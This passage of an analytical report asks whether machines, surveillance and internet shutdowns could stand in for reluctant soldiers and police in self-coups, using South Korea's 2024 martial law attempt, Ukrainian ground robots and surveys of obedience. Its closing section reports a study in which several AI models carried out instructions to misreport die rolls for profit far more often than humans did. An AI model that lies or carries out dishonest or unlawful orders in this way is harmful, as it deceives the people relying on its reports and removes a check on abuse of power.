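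These prisoners all walked out because they believed that staying would kill them, so no one had to drag them. If lawmakers had refused to leave their seats, the robot's operator would have had to choose between carrying out the threat and giving up.

A robot can also carry someone who wants to go. On 25 April 2026, a Ukrainian unit sent one to collect a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the fighting near Lyman. A blanket on the robot read "Grandma, get on!", and she got on, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Ukrainian robots evacuate wounded soldiers too. These missions depend on the passenger cooperating or on other people doing the loading.

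The most direct evidence on whether robots could clear a parliament comes from the crews who operate them. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, based on a visit to the Ukrainian unit NC13 in September 2026, reports that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. NC13 praises its robots highly, and Ukraine's army has more experience using them than almost any other.

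Police have come slightly closer to restraining someone by machine. In September 2024, officers in Lubbock, Texas, were trying to arrest an armed man in a motel room. According to press reports, they sent in a remotely controlled robot that released tear gas, and when the man climbed out of a window, the robot drove onto him and pinned him down until officers handcuffed him. The robot restrained only one man, who was already on the ground, and it could have badly hurt him.

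In Barnstable, Massachusetts, in March 2024, by contrast, a man who had barricaded himself in a house knocked over a police robot dog and then shot it. Dealing with forty lawmakers, surrounded by aides and furniture, would have been much harder than either case.

### The people behind each machine

Armies and police forces rarely publish how many people it takes to run a machine, so the table lists only the roles that public reports describe. In every case a person seems to have decided on each use of force, though some of the machines found or tracked people by themselves.

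| Machine | Control | People behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tear-gas drones, Gaza, 2018 | Remote control | Pilots, and large numbers of soldiers along the fence |
| Tear-gas drones, Shambhu, 2024 | Remote control | Pilots, and lines of police at the barriers |
| Sentry guns, Korean border, 2010 | Remote control of firing, automated detection (automatic firing disputed) | Operators in a command centre, and the border garrison |
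| Turrets, al-Aroub, 2022 | Remote control, automated tracking | Operators, and soldiers nearby |
| Robot holding a position, Ukraine, 2025 | Remote control, automated spotting | Operators, observers, a command post, and a crew to maintain and reload it |
| Robots taking prisoners, Ukraine, 2025 | Remote control | Pilots for the ground robots and for drones overhead |
| Patrol robot, New York, 2023–24 | Mostly supervised autonomy | Usually a police officer beside it |
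| Police robot, Lubbock, 2024 | Remote control | An operator, and the officers who made the arrest |

Only the New York robot moved mostly by itself, and it had no weapon. None of these machines is known to have used force while fully autonomous. Zinkevych, who has as much reason as anyone to want more automation, told CNN that a human must always make the final decision, because a machine might malfunction or mistake a friend for an enemy.

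The Ukrainian reports best describe the staff these robots need. Reuters describes a workshop where mechanics prepare the vehicles and a command centre where operators sit at screens with controllers. A manufacturer's head of research says in TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'* that operators can work 50 kilometres from the robot and hand over to a colleague when they are tired. Watching one robot around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes at least three people, not counting anyone who repairs it. A two-hour operation at a parliament would need only one shift.

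In an assault, the operator sees the ground from a camera mounted low on the robot, so a second crew usually flies a drone overhead to show what lies ahead, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). The Lowy Institute calls ground robots labour-intensive to deploy. Supplying the robots takes more people. BGR reports that Ukraine has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, and that an officer complained that their motors, power connectors and even nuts and bolts differ.

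NC13 claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained in an interview with Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that this is the number of people who would otherwise have gone on the unit's missions. Destroying one dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two explosive robots instead.

The total looks high. The unit reports more than 400 strikes, and even at eight people each, 400 strikes would account for only 3,200. The total may include other missions, such as the long defence of a position, where soldiers would have rotated. It also leaves out the pilots, mechanics and planners who replaced the infantry, so it measures how many people the robots kept out of danger, and the number who had to agree to the mission fell by less.

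Robots at the Assembly could have reduced the number of soldiers who had to face their fellow citizens in a corridor. But they would also have required operators, technicians and commanders, any of whom could have stalled as Colonel Cho did.

### Why killing is easier than restraining

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. After hours of negotiations, the police did not want to send anyone round the corner to reach him, so they sent the robot, which only had to carry an explosive near him. It was the first time American police were known to have killed someone with a robot.

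Restraining him would have required much more. To hold a struggling person safely, an enforcer has to keep adjusting their grip as the person twists, notice when the person can't breathe, and let go when the person gives up. Moving an adult who goes limp usually takes at least two people. No robot in the public record does this, and the difficulty is as much judgement as strength. Setting off an explosive or firing a machine gun requires none of these abilities once someone has decided to do it.

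Tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets fall between the two. Police often call them "less lethal" rather than "nonlethal" because these weapons sometimes kill. They can make people leave an open space, but people determined to stay can often endure them for a while, and they cannot physically remove anyone from a room.

A leader who relied on the machines of 2026 could therefore have watched, frightened or killed people, but he would have struggled to remove them by force without killing them. If lawmakers had ignored the threat, he would have had to back down on live television or open fire. Human soldiers gave Yoon a third option, dragging people out, but several of his officers declined to use it.

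Killing lawmakers would not necessarily have brought down any of these presidents, though it could have turned the army, the public and foreign allies against him. In October 1993, President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on Russia's parliament building after a two-week standoff. The official count was about 150 dead. Yeltsin won, and Western governments continued to support him.

But some of parliament's defenders were armed and had attacked other buildings the day before, which gave Yeltsin an excuse Yoon would not have had. Even then, people carried out the last stage. Officers from a special forces unit that had been reluctant to storm the building went in and negotiated with those inside, most of whom came out alive.

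In South Korea, Chun Doo-hwan's troops killed more than 150 civilians in the city of Gwangju in May 1980, and he ruled until 1988. Peru's commanders did not turn against Boluarte after the deaths in Ayacucho and Juliaca either. An army that already accepts a leader as legitimate may tolerate a lot of killing on the leader's behalf.

Yoon was in a weaker position than any of these leaders. His party and his officers were already divided, and the victims would have included elected politicians whom viewers knew by name. Killing them would probably have brought the rest of the army into the streets against him. Foreign pressure did much to change the generals' minds in Guatemala, and shooting legislators there would very likely have brought heavier sanctions sooner.

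Distance could also make it easier to order an attack. Elke Schwarz, an expert on military technology quoted by TechRadar, warns that remotely operated weapons may lower the threshold for using force, and that civilians may suffer as a result. If she is right, the main danger from crude machines in a self-coup is that a leader who could not get soldiers to carry lawmakers out could have the lawmakers killed instead, though this would not necessarily make the self-coup succeed.

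### South Korea's robots after Yoon

The South Korean army is moving quickly towards robots, mainly because it is short of recruits. Its standing forces fell by 20 percent in six years, to 450,000, and the Defence Ministry expects 350,000 by 2040. In May 2026, the ministry told Bloomberg it was discussing cooperation with Hyundai Motor, which owns Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics. It had not settled the details. A Korean newspaper had reported that the army was considering robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics, none of which involves fighting or handling people.

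Other projects have similar aims. The country's first multipurpose military ground robot, the Arion-SMET, can follow a soldier and carry about 450 kilograms of supplies. *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the robot's maker, Hanwha Aerospace, signed a production contract on 4 September 2026 and that infantry units will receive the first vehicles in 2027. Hanwha bought Samsung Techwin, the maker of the border sentry, in 2015. In October 2026, the ministry opened a research centre that will train humanoid and multilegged robots. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) lists their intended tasks as clearing mines, disposing of bombs and detecting dangerous chemicals.

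On 14 October 2026, the army demonstrated how it hopes to fight in 2040. Drones laid smoke and uncrewed vehicles went first through the obstacles. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reports that crewed forces then followed to secure the objectives. Even in this vision of the future, people take and hold the ground. The experimental unit the army set up in January has separate elements for networks, cyber operations and support as well as for robots and drones, which again suggests that such a force needs many kinds of specialist.

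In December 2024, Yoon had surveillance drones and some prototypes, but no fleet of ground robots to send to the Assembly. With South Korea's 2026 equipment, he would have had better cameras, more prototypes and some bomb-disposal and supply robots. None of this equipment is known to be able to take a lawmaker by the arm. Anyone arguing that machines would have saved Yoon therefore has to assume he had foreign or future equipment.

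Timing also affects how much a machine would have needed to do. In Guatemala, police closed Congress before its members arrived, so a machine that could only block an entrance might have been enough. In Seoul, many lawmakers were already inside by the time Yoon gave the order to drag them out, so blocking the doors no longer mattered much.

### From a battlefield to a capital in peacetime

Most of the evidence on ground robots comes from the war in Ukraine, where conditions are in some ways much harsher than in a capital. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that robots near Kupiansk once completed 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of mines and explosive drones. Russian sources claim that Russian drones stopped an attack by 28 robots near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, but Defence24 could not confirm this. A robot outside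 South Korea's National Assembly would have faced neither mines nor explosive drones, and it could have driven on a paved road with its crew parked nearby.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) identifies two other limits: the machines have trouble navigating complicated terrain, and their radio link to the operator is weak. Both would probably be smaller problems in a mapped city where nobody was jamming the signal. Lindsay argues more generally in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has done well in peaceful commerce partly because it has data and stable rules there, and that war offers much less of both. A capital in peacetime is closer to the commercial setting, so failures in Ukraine do not prove that the same machines would fail in Seoul.

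Identifying the people around the machine is a greater difficulty. On the front line, an operator can treat nearly anyone who approaches from the other side as an enemy. The software on the robot that held its position for 45 days learned to recognise soldiers from combat footage, which would not help it pick out an opposition lawmaker among aides and reporters. Soldiers at the Assembly also had trouble identifying lawmakers, but they could ask people their names.

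Military writers tend to argue that controlling a population still requires human forces. Mandle (2025), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, says that security operations during and after a war will still rely on humans to defend territory and influence populations. *Ghost in the Machine* warns that a force built around machines may end up needing many foot soldiers to regain control on the ground. Both works are about wars between states, and Mandle writes mostly about aerial drones. Their conclusions would apply more directly to governing a country after a self-coup than to closing one building for a night, which needs far fewer people.

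The record is also uneven because army units publish their successes, partly to raise money and attract recruits, and manufacturers have robots to sell. Failed attacks are less likely to appear unless the other side films them. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* reports that supply and evacuation, rather than the fighting the public sees, account for the overwhelming majority of Ukrainian ground-robot missions.

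Ukraine's operators also want their missions to succeed, since they are defending their own country against an invader. Their performance is therefore very weak evidence of what they would do if a president told them to drive a robot into their own parliament. The police pilots in Haryana did fly against fellow citizens, but dropping gas on a highway protest is far less extreme than attacking a legislature, and they had the support of an elected state government whose authority nobody in their chain of command disputed.

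## The field record of machines: finding and arresting people, and cutting communications

Finding people and cutting their communications were the tasks where machines had the best chance of replacing reluctant people in the four attempts. Governments have used software for both for years, and neither requires physical strength. By contrast, no robot in the public record could have carried a struggling lawmaker out of the chamber in Seoul.

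### Identifying and locating people

To arrest someone, the authorities have to identify, locate, seize and move them, then keep them in custody. Software now does much of the identifying and locating.

In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition cameras and, by its own count, made 962 arrests after alerts. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, report that 13 British forces use vans fitted with such cameras, and that operators have considerable freedom to decide when their use is justified. The vans can only scan people who walk past, so they would not find a politician hiding in a friend's flat.

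Moscow introduced its Sfera system as a way for metro passengers to pay by facial recognition. Sania and colleagues write that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any demonstration had begun.

Few studies measure whether such systems reduce unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after protests. Good weather usually brings protesters out, but this effect was weaker where governments had bought more of the technology. The study covers years of policing, so it reveals little about a coup attempt that lasts a single night.

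A facial recognition match has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police announced they would not punish them.

Phones are more useful than cameras for finding someone indoors. In the months before Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, officials ordered telecom companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls and track phones without the companies' help, according to a Reuters investigation published by the Taipei Times (2021). The Norwegian operator Telenor warned publicly that the authorities would no longer need approval for each case. Not every company installed the full system, but industry sources said the army was tracing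 SIM cards after the coup.

The system removed the telecom employee who might have asked for a warrant, but not everyone else who might object. A civil servant helping the ousted politicians told Reuters that sympathisers inside the junta had warned them about the tracing, so they kept changing SIM cards.

South Korea could also locate people by phone. During a Covid-19 outbreak in Seoul's Itaewon district in May 2020, mobile carriers gave the city a list of 10,905 people whose phones had been near the affected nightclubs. A law on infectious diseases allowed this, but the officers looking for politicians in December 2024 had no such law.

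### Taking hold of people and keeping them

American immigration enforcement shows that arrests still take many people even when software makes identification easier. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces. In January 2026, the government said that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in under a year, more than doubling its force. The comparison is rough because ICE was also under pressure to make many more arrests, but the app did not remove the need for more officers.

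The South Korean plan relied on people for every step after locating the targets. The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Group Chat* describes a message with orders for the arrest teams to seize whichever of Speaker Woo Won-shik, Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon they saw first, and take him to a detention facility. Another message mentioned ropes and handcuffs. Each team would have had to get its prisoner through a crowd and into a car.

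Someone would then have had to hold the prisoners. A special counsel charged Yoon's justice minister, Park Sung-jae, over several acts that night, including having officials check how many more people the prisons could take. Park denied wrongdoing. The ministry's inspector general, Ryu Hyuk, resigned in protest the same night.

Lasting custody also needs a legal basis. South Korean law protects lawmakers from arrest under martial law unless officers catch them committing a crime. According to Asia Business Daily's summary of the judgment, Yoon meant to detain opposition leaders for violating the martial law decree itself. Judges could have rejected that reasoning within days. Even Myanmar's army, which had already locked up Aung San Suu Kyi, had the police charge her with illegally importing walkie-talkies so that she could be held longer under ordinary law.

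Electronic monitoring can reduce the number of guards needed to watch a person under house arrest, but an ankle monitor cannot stop that person from leaving. In November 2025, while under house arrest, Bolsonaro damaged his ankle monitor with a soldering iron. The device alerted the authorities, and federal police officers went to his house and took him into custody.

### Could nobody find the targets, or would nobody seize them?

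On the night of martial law, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence commander, said that arrest teams had set out but that he did not know where their targets were, and he asked for help tracking them. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS 1st Deputy Director* reports this account from Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the spy agency.

Yoon's side challenged Hong's story, and the list Hong had written down became a central issue at the impeachment trial, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note* (2025). A later ruling supports Hong. In August 2026, an appeals court increased the sentence of his former boss, the agency's head, to two and a half years, partly for falsely denying that there had been an arrest order. The judges found that the agency head had received a report of one that day, according to The Korea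 Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026).

Yeo also asked the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to track about 15 people. Cho did not recognize one of the names and had to ask about it, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Cho testified that he told Yeo tracking required a court warrant and was not possible at that moment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *George Ho* (the translated headline garbles Cho's name). He thought Yeo must not understand how investigations worked.

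With a system like Myanmar's, which let the army track phones directly, the army would not have needed Hong or Cho. The system would have done little to help find the three priority targets, who were in plain view at the Assembly. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* reports that people saw Woo, 67, climb a fence to get in. Tracking the other 11 would have mattered only if the teams had been willing to detain them.

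The evidence on the teams is mixed. Their head of investigations, Kim Dae-woo, testified that he wrote down 14 names on Yeo's orders but did not tell anyone to arrest them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Officer Testifies*. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the group chat, and he had an obvious reason to play down his role. The Korean news site Bizhankook reports that counterintelligence agents deliberately stalled. If so, knowing where all 14 people were would have given the teams one less excuse for delay, but would not have made them willing to carry out the arrests.

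| Attempt | Main targets | Could the authorities find them? | Why the arrests failed or never began |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | 14 people | Yes for the three priorities, uncertain for the rest | The teams moved slowly, and the crowd and barricades protected the priority targets |
| Brazil, 2022 | Public officials, including Moraes | Yes, and prosecutors said plotters had tracked Moraes | Bolsonaro never signed a decree |
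| Peru, 2022 | The attorney general | Almost certainly, since she held a public office | The police chief did not carry out the order |
| Guatemala, 1993 | The heads of Congress and the Supreme Court, and the ombudsman | Yes at first, because police surrounded their homes | The ombudsman escaped, and nobody arrested him when he reappeared |

Guatemala is the only case in which better tracking might clearly have led to another arrest, and only until the ombudsman reappeared in public.

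Over weeks or months, finding people matters more. Soon after Myanmar's coup, men came to arrest Zaw Thurein Tun, a member of a computer professionals' association. He fled and helped direct a civil disobedience campaign from hiding, according to The New York Times' *A digital firewall in Myanmar, built with guns and wire cutters* (2021). A ruler still in power after the first night needs to find hundreds of organisers like him, most of whom soldiers would not recognise.

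### Who has to act to cut communications

Soldiers in Myanmar carried rifles and wire cutters into data centres before dawn on 1 February 2021. They ordered technicians to switch off the internet, and they cut cables without knowing what the cables were for, according to a New York Times report in The Japan Times (2021). Employees at one centre resisted, and soldiers held them at gunpoint. Most of the internet service returned within hours.

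In later shutdowns, the army relied mainly on orders to companies, and threats largely replaced the use of force. It took direct control of state-owned operators that had more than half of the country's mobile subscriptions, and it threatened staff at the telecom regulator, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021). When executives at two foreign-owned companies protested, officials told them to keep quiet or lose their licences. By March, the army had cut off mobile data altogether. An industry source told Reuters that everyone knew soldiers could come back and cut the wires.

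Iran needed even fewer soldiers to cut communications. Filter Watch's *Iran* (2026), a technical analysis of the country's shutdowns, found that internet companies went offline at very different times during the November 2019 protests. In 2022, the three main mobile networks went dark from 4 p.m. until around midnight for 13 consecutive days. On the evening of 8 January 2026, nearly all communications failed together, including the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) estimates that this cut off 92 million people.

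According to CircleID's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a small group, Iran's Supreme National Security Council, gave the orders directly and sidelined the communications ministry. The authorities then began to restore access only for approved services and users. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) says this system blocks the global internet by default. Software keeps out everything officials have not approved, so they no longer have to find each new site they dislike.

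China once relied on thousands of police and party workers to censor social media by hand. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, write that machine learning had begun to assist these workers and sometimes replace them.

Cutting communications therefore depends less on soldiers than the other three tasks do, but it still requires regulators to pass on the order, company executives to accept it, and engineers to carry it out. Power companies can matter too. In 2025, Thailand cut electricity and internet service to parts of Myanmar near the border to try to stop online scams, but the scam centres switched to generators and satellite links.

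Three carriers run nearly all of South Korea's mobile service. If Yoon had ordered a national shutdown, perhaps a few dozen executives and engineers could have carried it out or stalled it, far fewer than the thousands of soldiers and police he sent out. Nobody has reported such an order. His interior minister's alleged call to the fire agency concerned a handful of news outlets, and in 1993 Serrano's police had only newspapers and broadcasters to silence.

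Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, publishes the main yearly count. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. It links 125 to armed conflict, 64 to protests or political instability, and 12 to elections, with some overlap. The total includes 94 blocks on particular platforms and many local shutdowns, so not all of them cut off a whole country's internet. Still, the count shows that officials and engineers in many countries routinely carry out such orders.

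### What shutdowns cost, and how they fail

Satellite internet lets people bypass local internet companies. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite service in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Several took many people to enforce. In Myanmar, armed groups on both sides closed satellite internet cafés, confiscated equipment and arrested its owners. Syria's government seized devices that had connected more than 5,000 people. Satellite internet may therefore restore some of the dependence on enforcers that central control of the network had removed.

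People can also record events during a blackout and share the footage later. During Tanzania's five-day blackout after the October 2025 election, residents filmed violence by the security forces. Activists got some of the videos out in small batches and published more when the connection returned. A five-day delay would not have mattered much to someone documenting a massacre, but the Assembly in Seoul ended martial law in two and a half hours.

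Shutdowns also hurt the governments that impose them. Iran spent nearly a decade building a domestic network so that the state and the economy could keep working while ordinary people were cut off from the world, according to The Irish Times' *How Iran cut off the internet* (2026). But in January 2026, text messaging almost stopped, and land registries and healthcare systems went offline. A later wartime blackout left businesses unable to function, DW reports, and lasted about 88 days for ordinary users, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's internet blackout was decades in the making*.

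The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 directly cost about $90 million. Myanmar's junta restored local banking apps first, which suggests that it felt the economic damage. One night without internet would have cost South Korea far less than 88 days cost Iran, so economic loss alone would probably not have stopped Yoon.

A shutdown also alarms people, which is a more immediate problem. Crowds in Egypt grew after the government shut off the internet, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places during the blackout, perhaps because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. An internet analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) says governments have since used shutdowns with far more success.

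Nepal's government had less success in September 2025, when it banned 26 social media platforms. The ban set off protests, and security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Anger about corruption and the economy was already widespread, so the ban was probably a trigger for the protests rather than their only cause.

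A blackout can also make violence easier. A rights group cited by Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 7,000 deaths in Iran's crackdown in early 2026. In Seoul, a helicopter crew at the Assembly worried about reporters taking pictures. Soldiers might have been rougher if they thought nobody could broadcast what they did, so cutting communications could have weakened their restraint even if machines replaced none of them.

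### Silence, false messages and the appearance of success

Singh argues that officers act on what they expect other officers to do. If so, controlling the news could matter more than controlling any building. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun could see on television that the Assembly was still meeting. Some soldiers reportedly stalled until the vote and then left. Without broadcasts or phones, they would have had to wait to hear the result through the chain of command. Fewer lawmakers and citizens would also have reached the Assembly, because many learned about martial law from a screen.

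Cutting communications would also have caused Yoon difficulties. He gave many of his orders by phone, and although he had secure handsets, a broad shutdown might have disrupted his own operation. Officers who lost contact with the outside world could have suspected a North Korean attack and turned to their usual commanders, some of whom were already holding back. Officers without information might also have waited, and waiting hurt Yoon more than anything else did.

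Turkey's failed military coup of July 2016 suggests that plotters have to cut off nearly all of their opponents' communications. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the army had taken over. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera, and urged people to go into the streets. Loyal officers and a large crowd defeated the coup by morning. In a self-coup, the president can already broadcast, and his opponents need another way to reach the public.

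A president who cut communications could also use AI-made messages to spread false information. A fake video of the Assembly's speaker accepting martial law, or of an army chief endorsing it, might persuade a hesitant colonel that the matter was settled. There is no public record of such a message deciding a seizure of power.

The closest attempts have mostly failed. In March 2022, hackers used a television station's website to show a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. The quality was poor, the government had warned people to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. There are no reports of any unit surrendering. Fakes are much better now, but Zelensky could still have answered a better one the same way.

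A fake video about a coup in France drew millions of views in December 2025. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had written to ask him what was going on. The video worried a well-informed person, but he checked with Macron before acting on it. A colonel who received a false message could also check it if his phone worked. If the networks were down, he might have only the message and his orders.

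Guatemala's defence minister carried out a similar deception without AI in 1993, when he announced that the vice president had offered to resign. People believed the claim for only a day, which was too short to settle who would be president, but a day would have been long enough to last until after the vote in Seoul.

AI could also produce many ordinary messages to make a president seem to have popular support. Karpa and colleagues describe how governments flood social media with material that suits them, which makes independent information harder to find. This works best as a long campaign. Officers deciding within an hour whether to obey would probably pay more attention to their own commanders than to strangers online.

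### Autocracies and the first night in a democracy

Most of this evidence comes from governments that had years to prepare. Myanmar's army already controlled several ministries and a quarter of the seats in parliament when officials ordered the tracking equipment. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services, so Moscow's police can search for protesters without breaking any rule. Iran's council had no reason to expect that a court would overrule it the next day.

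The people who run these systems also differ from those a new autocrat would inherit. An engineer at an Iranian telecom company has lived through several shutdowns and knows what happens to people who refuse. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, a Korean engineer would have been wondering whether the order was legal and who would be in power the next day. Iran's record shows that a government can cut off a country's communications when the people running its networks comply, but not how many of those people would comply in Seoul.

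Democracies have much of the equipment. Sania and colleagues report that one American company's number-plate cameras operate in over 6,000 cities, and that police often give reasons too vague for anyone to audit their searches of the records properly. They argue that private ownership and scattered control make abuse harder to detect. Scattered control might also hinder a president on the first night of a self-coup, because many businesses and police departments would hold the records. The study covers only six systems and leaves features that might prevent abuse to later research, so it shows how such systems can serve repression but not how often they do.

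Cho's refusal to track the politicians is better evidence about a democracy, because he received the request during the attempt. He told the court that he had not assumed martial law was illegal and that he believed he should cooperate with whatever the law allowed. As a defendant, he had reason to present himself as following the rules. If he was telling the truth, he refused because there was no warrant, and a tracking system that did not require one would have given Yeo the locations.

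## Surveys and tests of obedience: soldiers, machine operators and AI models

South Korea's police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he did not track politicians on the night of martial law because nobody had a warrant. One defendant's account can't show how often enforcers would refuse such a request. Researchers have looked for broader evidence by asking soldiers about hypothetical orders and giving AI models instructions that a conscientious person would refuse. The surveys of soldiers described here are all American, so they apply to the four countries only by analogy.

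### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, directed by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, surveyed 818 active-duty US troops. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025) reports that 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the other 80 percent as understanding their duty to uphold the constitution and human rights even against orders. When the lab asked for examples of unlawful orders, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians. None of the answers the lab has reported mentions closing a legislature.

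Fewer troops were willing to disobey particular orders. Only a third to a half said they would refuse an order to torture prisoners, to shoot civilians or deprive them of food, or to attack a city with a nuclear bomb. The order of the questions also affected the answers. When the question about the bomb came first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who first commented on the duty to disobey unlawful orders. If each version went to about half the sample, the standard error of this 13-point difference would be about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

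Willingness therefore seems to depend partly on whether anyone raises the question of legality. In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) ran an experiment on how US servicemembers respond to a president who undermines democracy, and found them divided. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect. The vote in Seoul was a bipartisan message of this kind, since members of Yoon's own party joined it. But most of the soldiers' known stalling happened before the vote, when they had no such message.

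Senior officers seem more willing to resist, at least when surveyed. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three American war colleges in 2020 and 2021. Most were lieutenant colonels or colonels, the same ranks as several of the officers who held back in Seoul. About 55 percent said they would probably resign if a civilian superior used the military to support one faction of the population during unrest, even if the order was lawful. About 35 percent supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, or deliberately delaying it, while only 15 percent would disobey it openly. Only 18 percent of the students at those colleges took part, and officers with strong views on dissent may have been more likely to respond.

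### From an answer to an action

UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* reports that Carpenter herself calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Survey respondents answer with no commander present and no career at stake. The war college officers' answers also look bold given that no senior officer resigned publicly in protest during Trump's first term.

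The best-known evidence that people overestimate how often others will refuse orders comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the highest level. In the standard version, 26 of 40 did. In a 1979 television interview that Blass (1999) quotes, Milgram concluded from the experiments that any medium-sized American town could supply enough staff for death camps like Nazi Germany's.

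Later research makes Milgram's volunteers look less blindly obedient. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2011 study in which people became less likely to comply as the experimenter's commands became more forceful. Milgram's volunteers could only continue or stop, whereas an enforcer can claim to have missed a radio message or ask for clarification. Some of the troops in Carpenter's survey said they would ask questions, create diversions or become "violently ill". Asking survey respondents only whether they would obey may exaggerate open refusal and miss a good deal of delay and evasion.

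Research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases of disobedience, cited in The Conversation, found that one soldier's refusal, even an indirect one, makes it easier for others to refuse. If so, a small minority of unwilling soldiers could affect a whole unit. Replacing most of the unit with machines would leave them fewer people to influence.

### Does distance make people more obedient?

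Milgram also varied the distance between the volunteer and the apparent victim. About 65 percent obeyed fully when the victim was in another room, 40 percent when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. But distance from the experimenter reduced obedience. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully.

On these results, obedience is most likely when a person is far from the target and close to a commander, as a drone operator usually is. The operator's equipment may also record every movement, so stalling would be easier to detect than a slow march across a bridge. The opinion article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'* (Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons make violence more distant and less hesitant, but it offers no measurements.

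Real drone operators can be distressed by their work. In a 2014 US Air Force study of 1,084 of them, about 4 percent reported symptoms that matched post-traumatic stress disorder. But operators can suffer after obeying, so this is weak evidence of how often they would refuse orders. Those in the study were also flying missions against foreign enemies that their superiors presented as lawful.

The few relevant people in South Korea did not all behave the same way. Colonel Kim Moon-sang was far from the Assembly when he refused to let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace, so distance did not make him compliant. The drone commander who sent aircraft over Pyongyang complied, apparently without knowing why Yoon wanted the flights. What operators know about a mission may matter as much as their distance from it.

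### How often AI models follow bad instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and machines the same chance to cheat in a task that paid more for reporting higher die rolls. They recruited 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report on their behalf, and 975 others to act as human agents, who earned more if they followed the instructions.

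When the instructions asked for cheating on the largest possible scale, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. Human agents refused far more often, even though refusing cost them money. Adding rules against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These models are old by 2026 standards, and lying for a few cents is very different from occupying a parliament. Still, the experiment is unusual in comparing people and machines directly.

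It also found that some ways of delegating make it easier to ask for something dishonest. When people reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest, but only about 15 percent chose full honesty when they could only set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. A president could similarly tell an autonomous system to "secure the Assembly" and leave it to work out the unlawful part. Kim Yong-hyun's hints to his commanders worked in much the same way. However, people who gave written instructions asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents.

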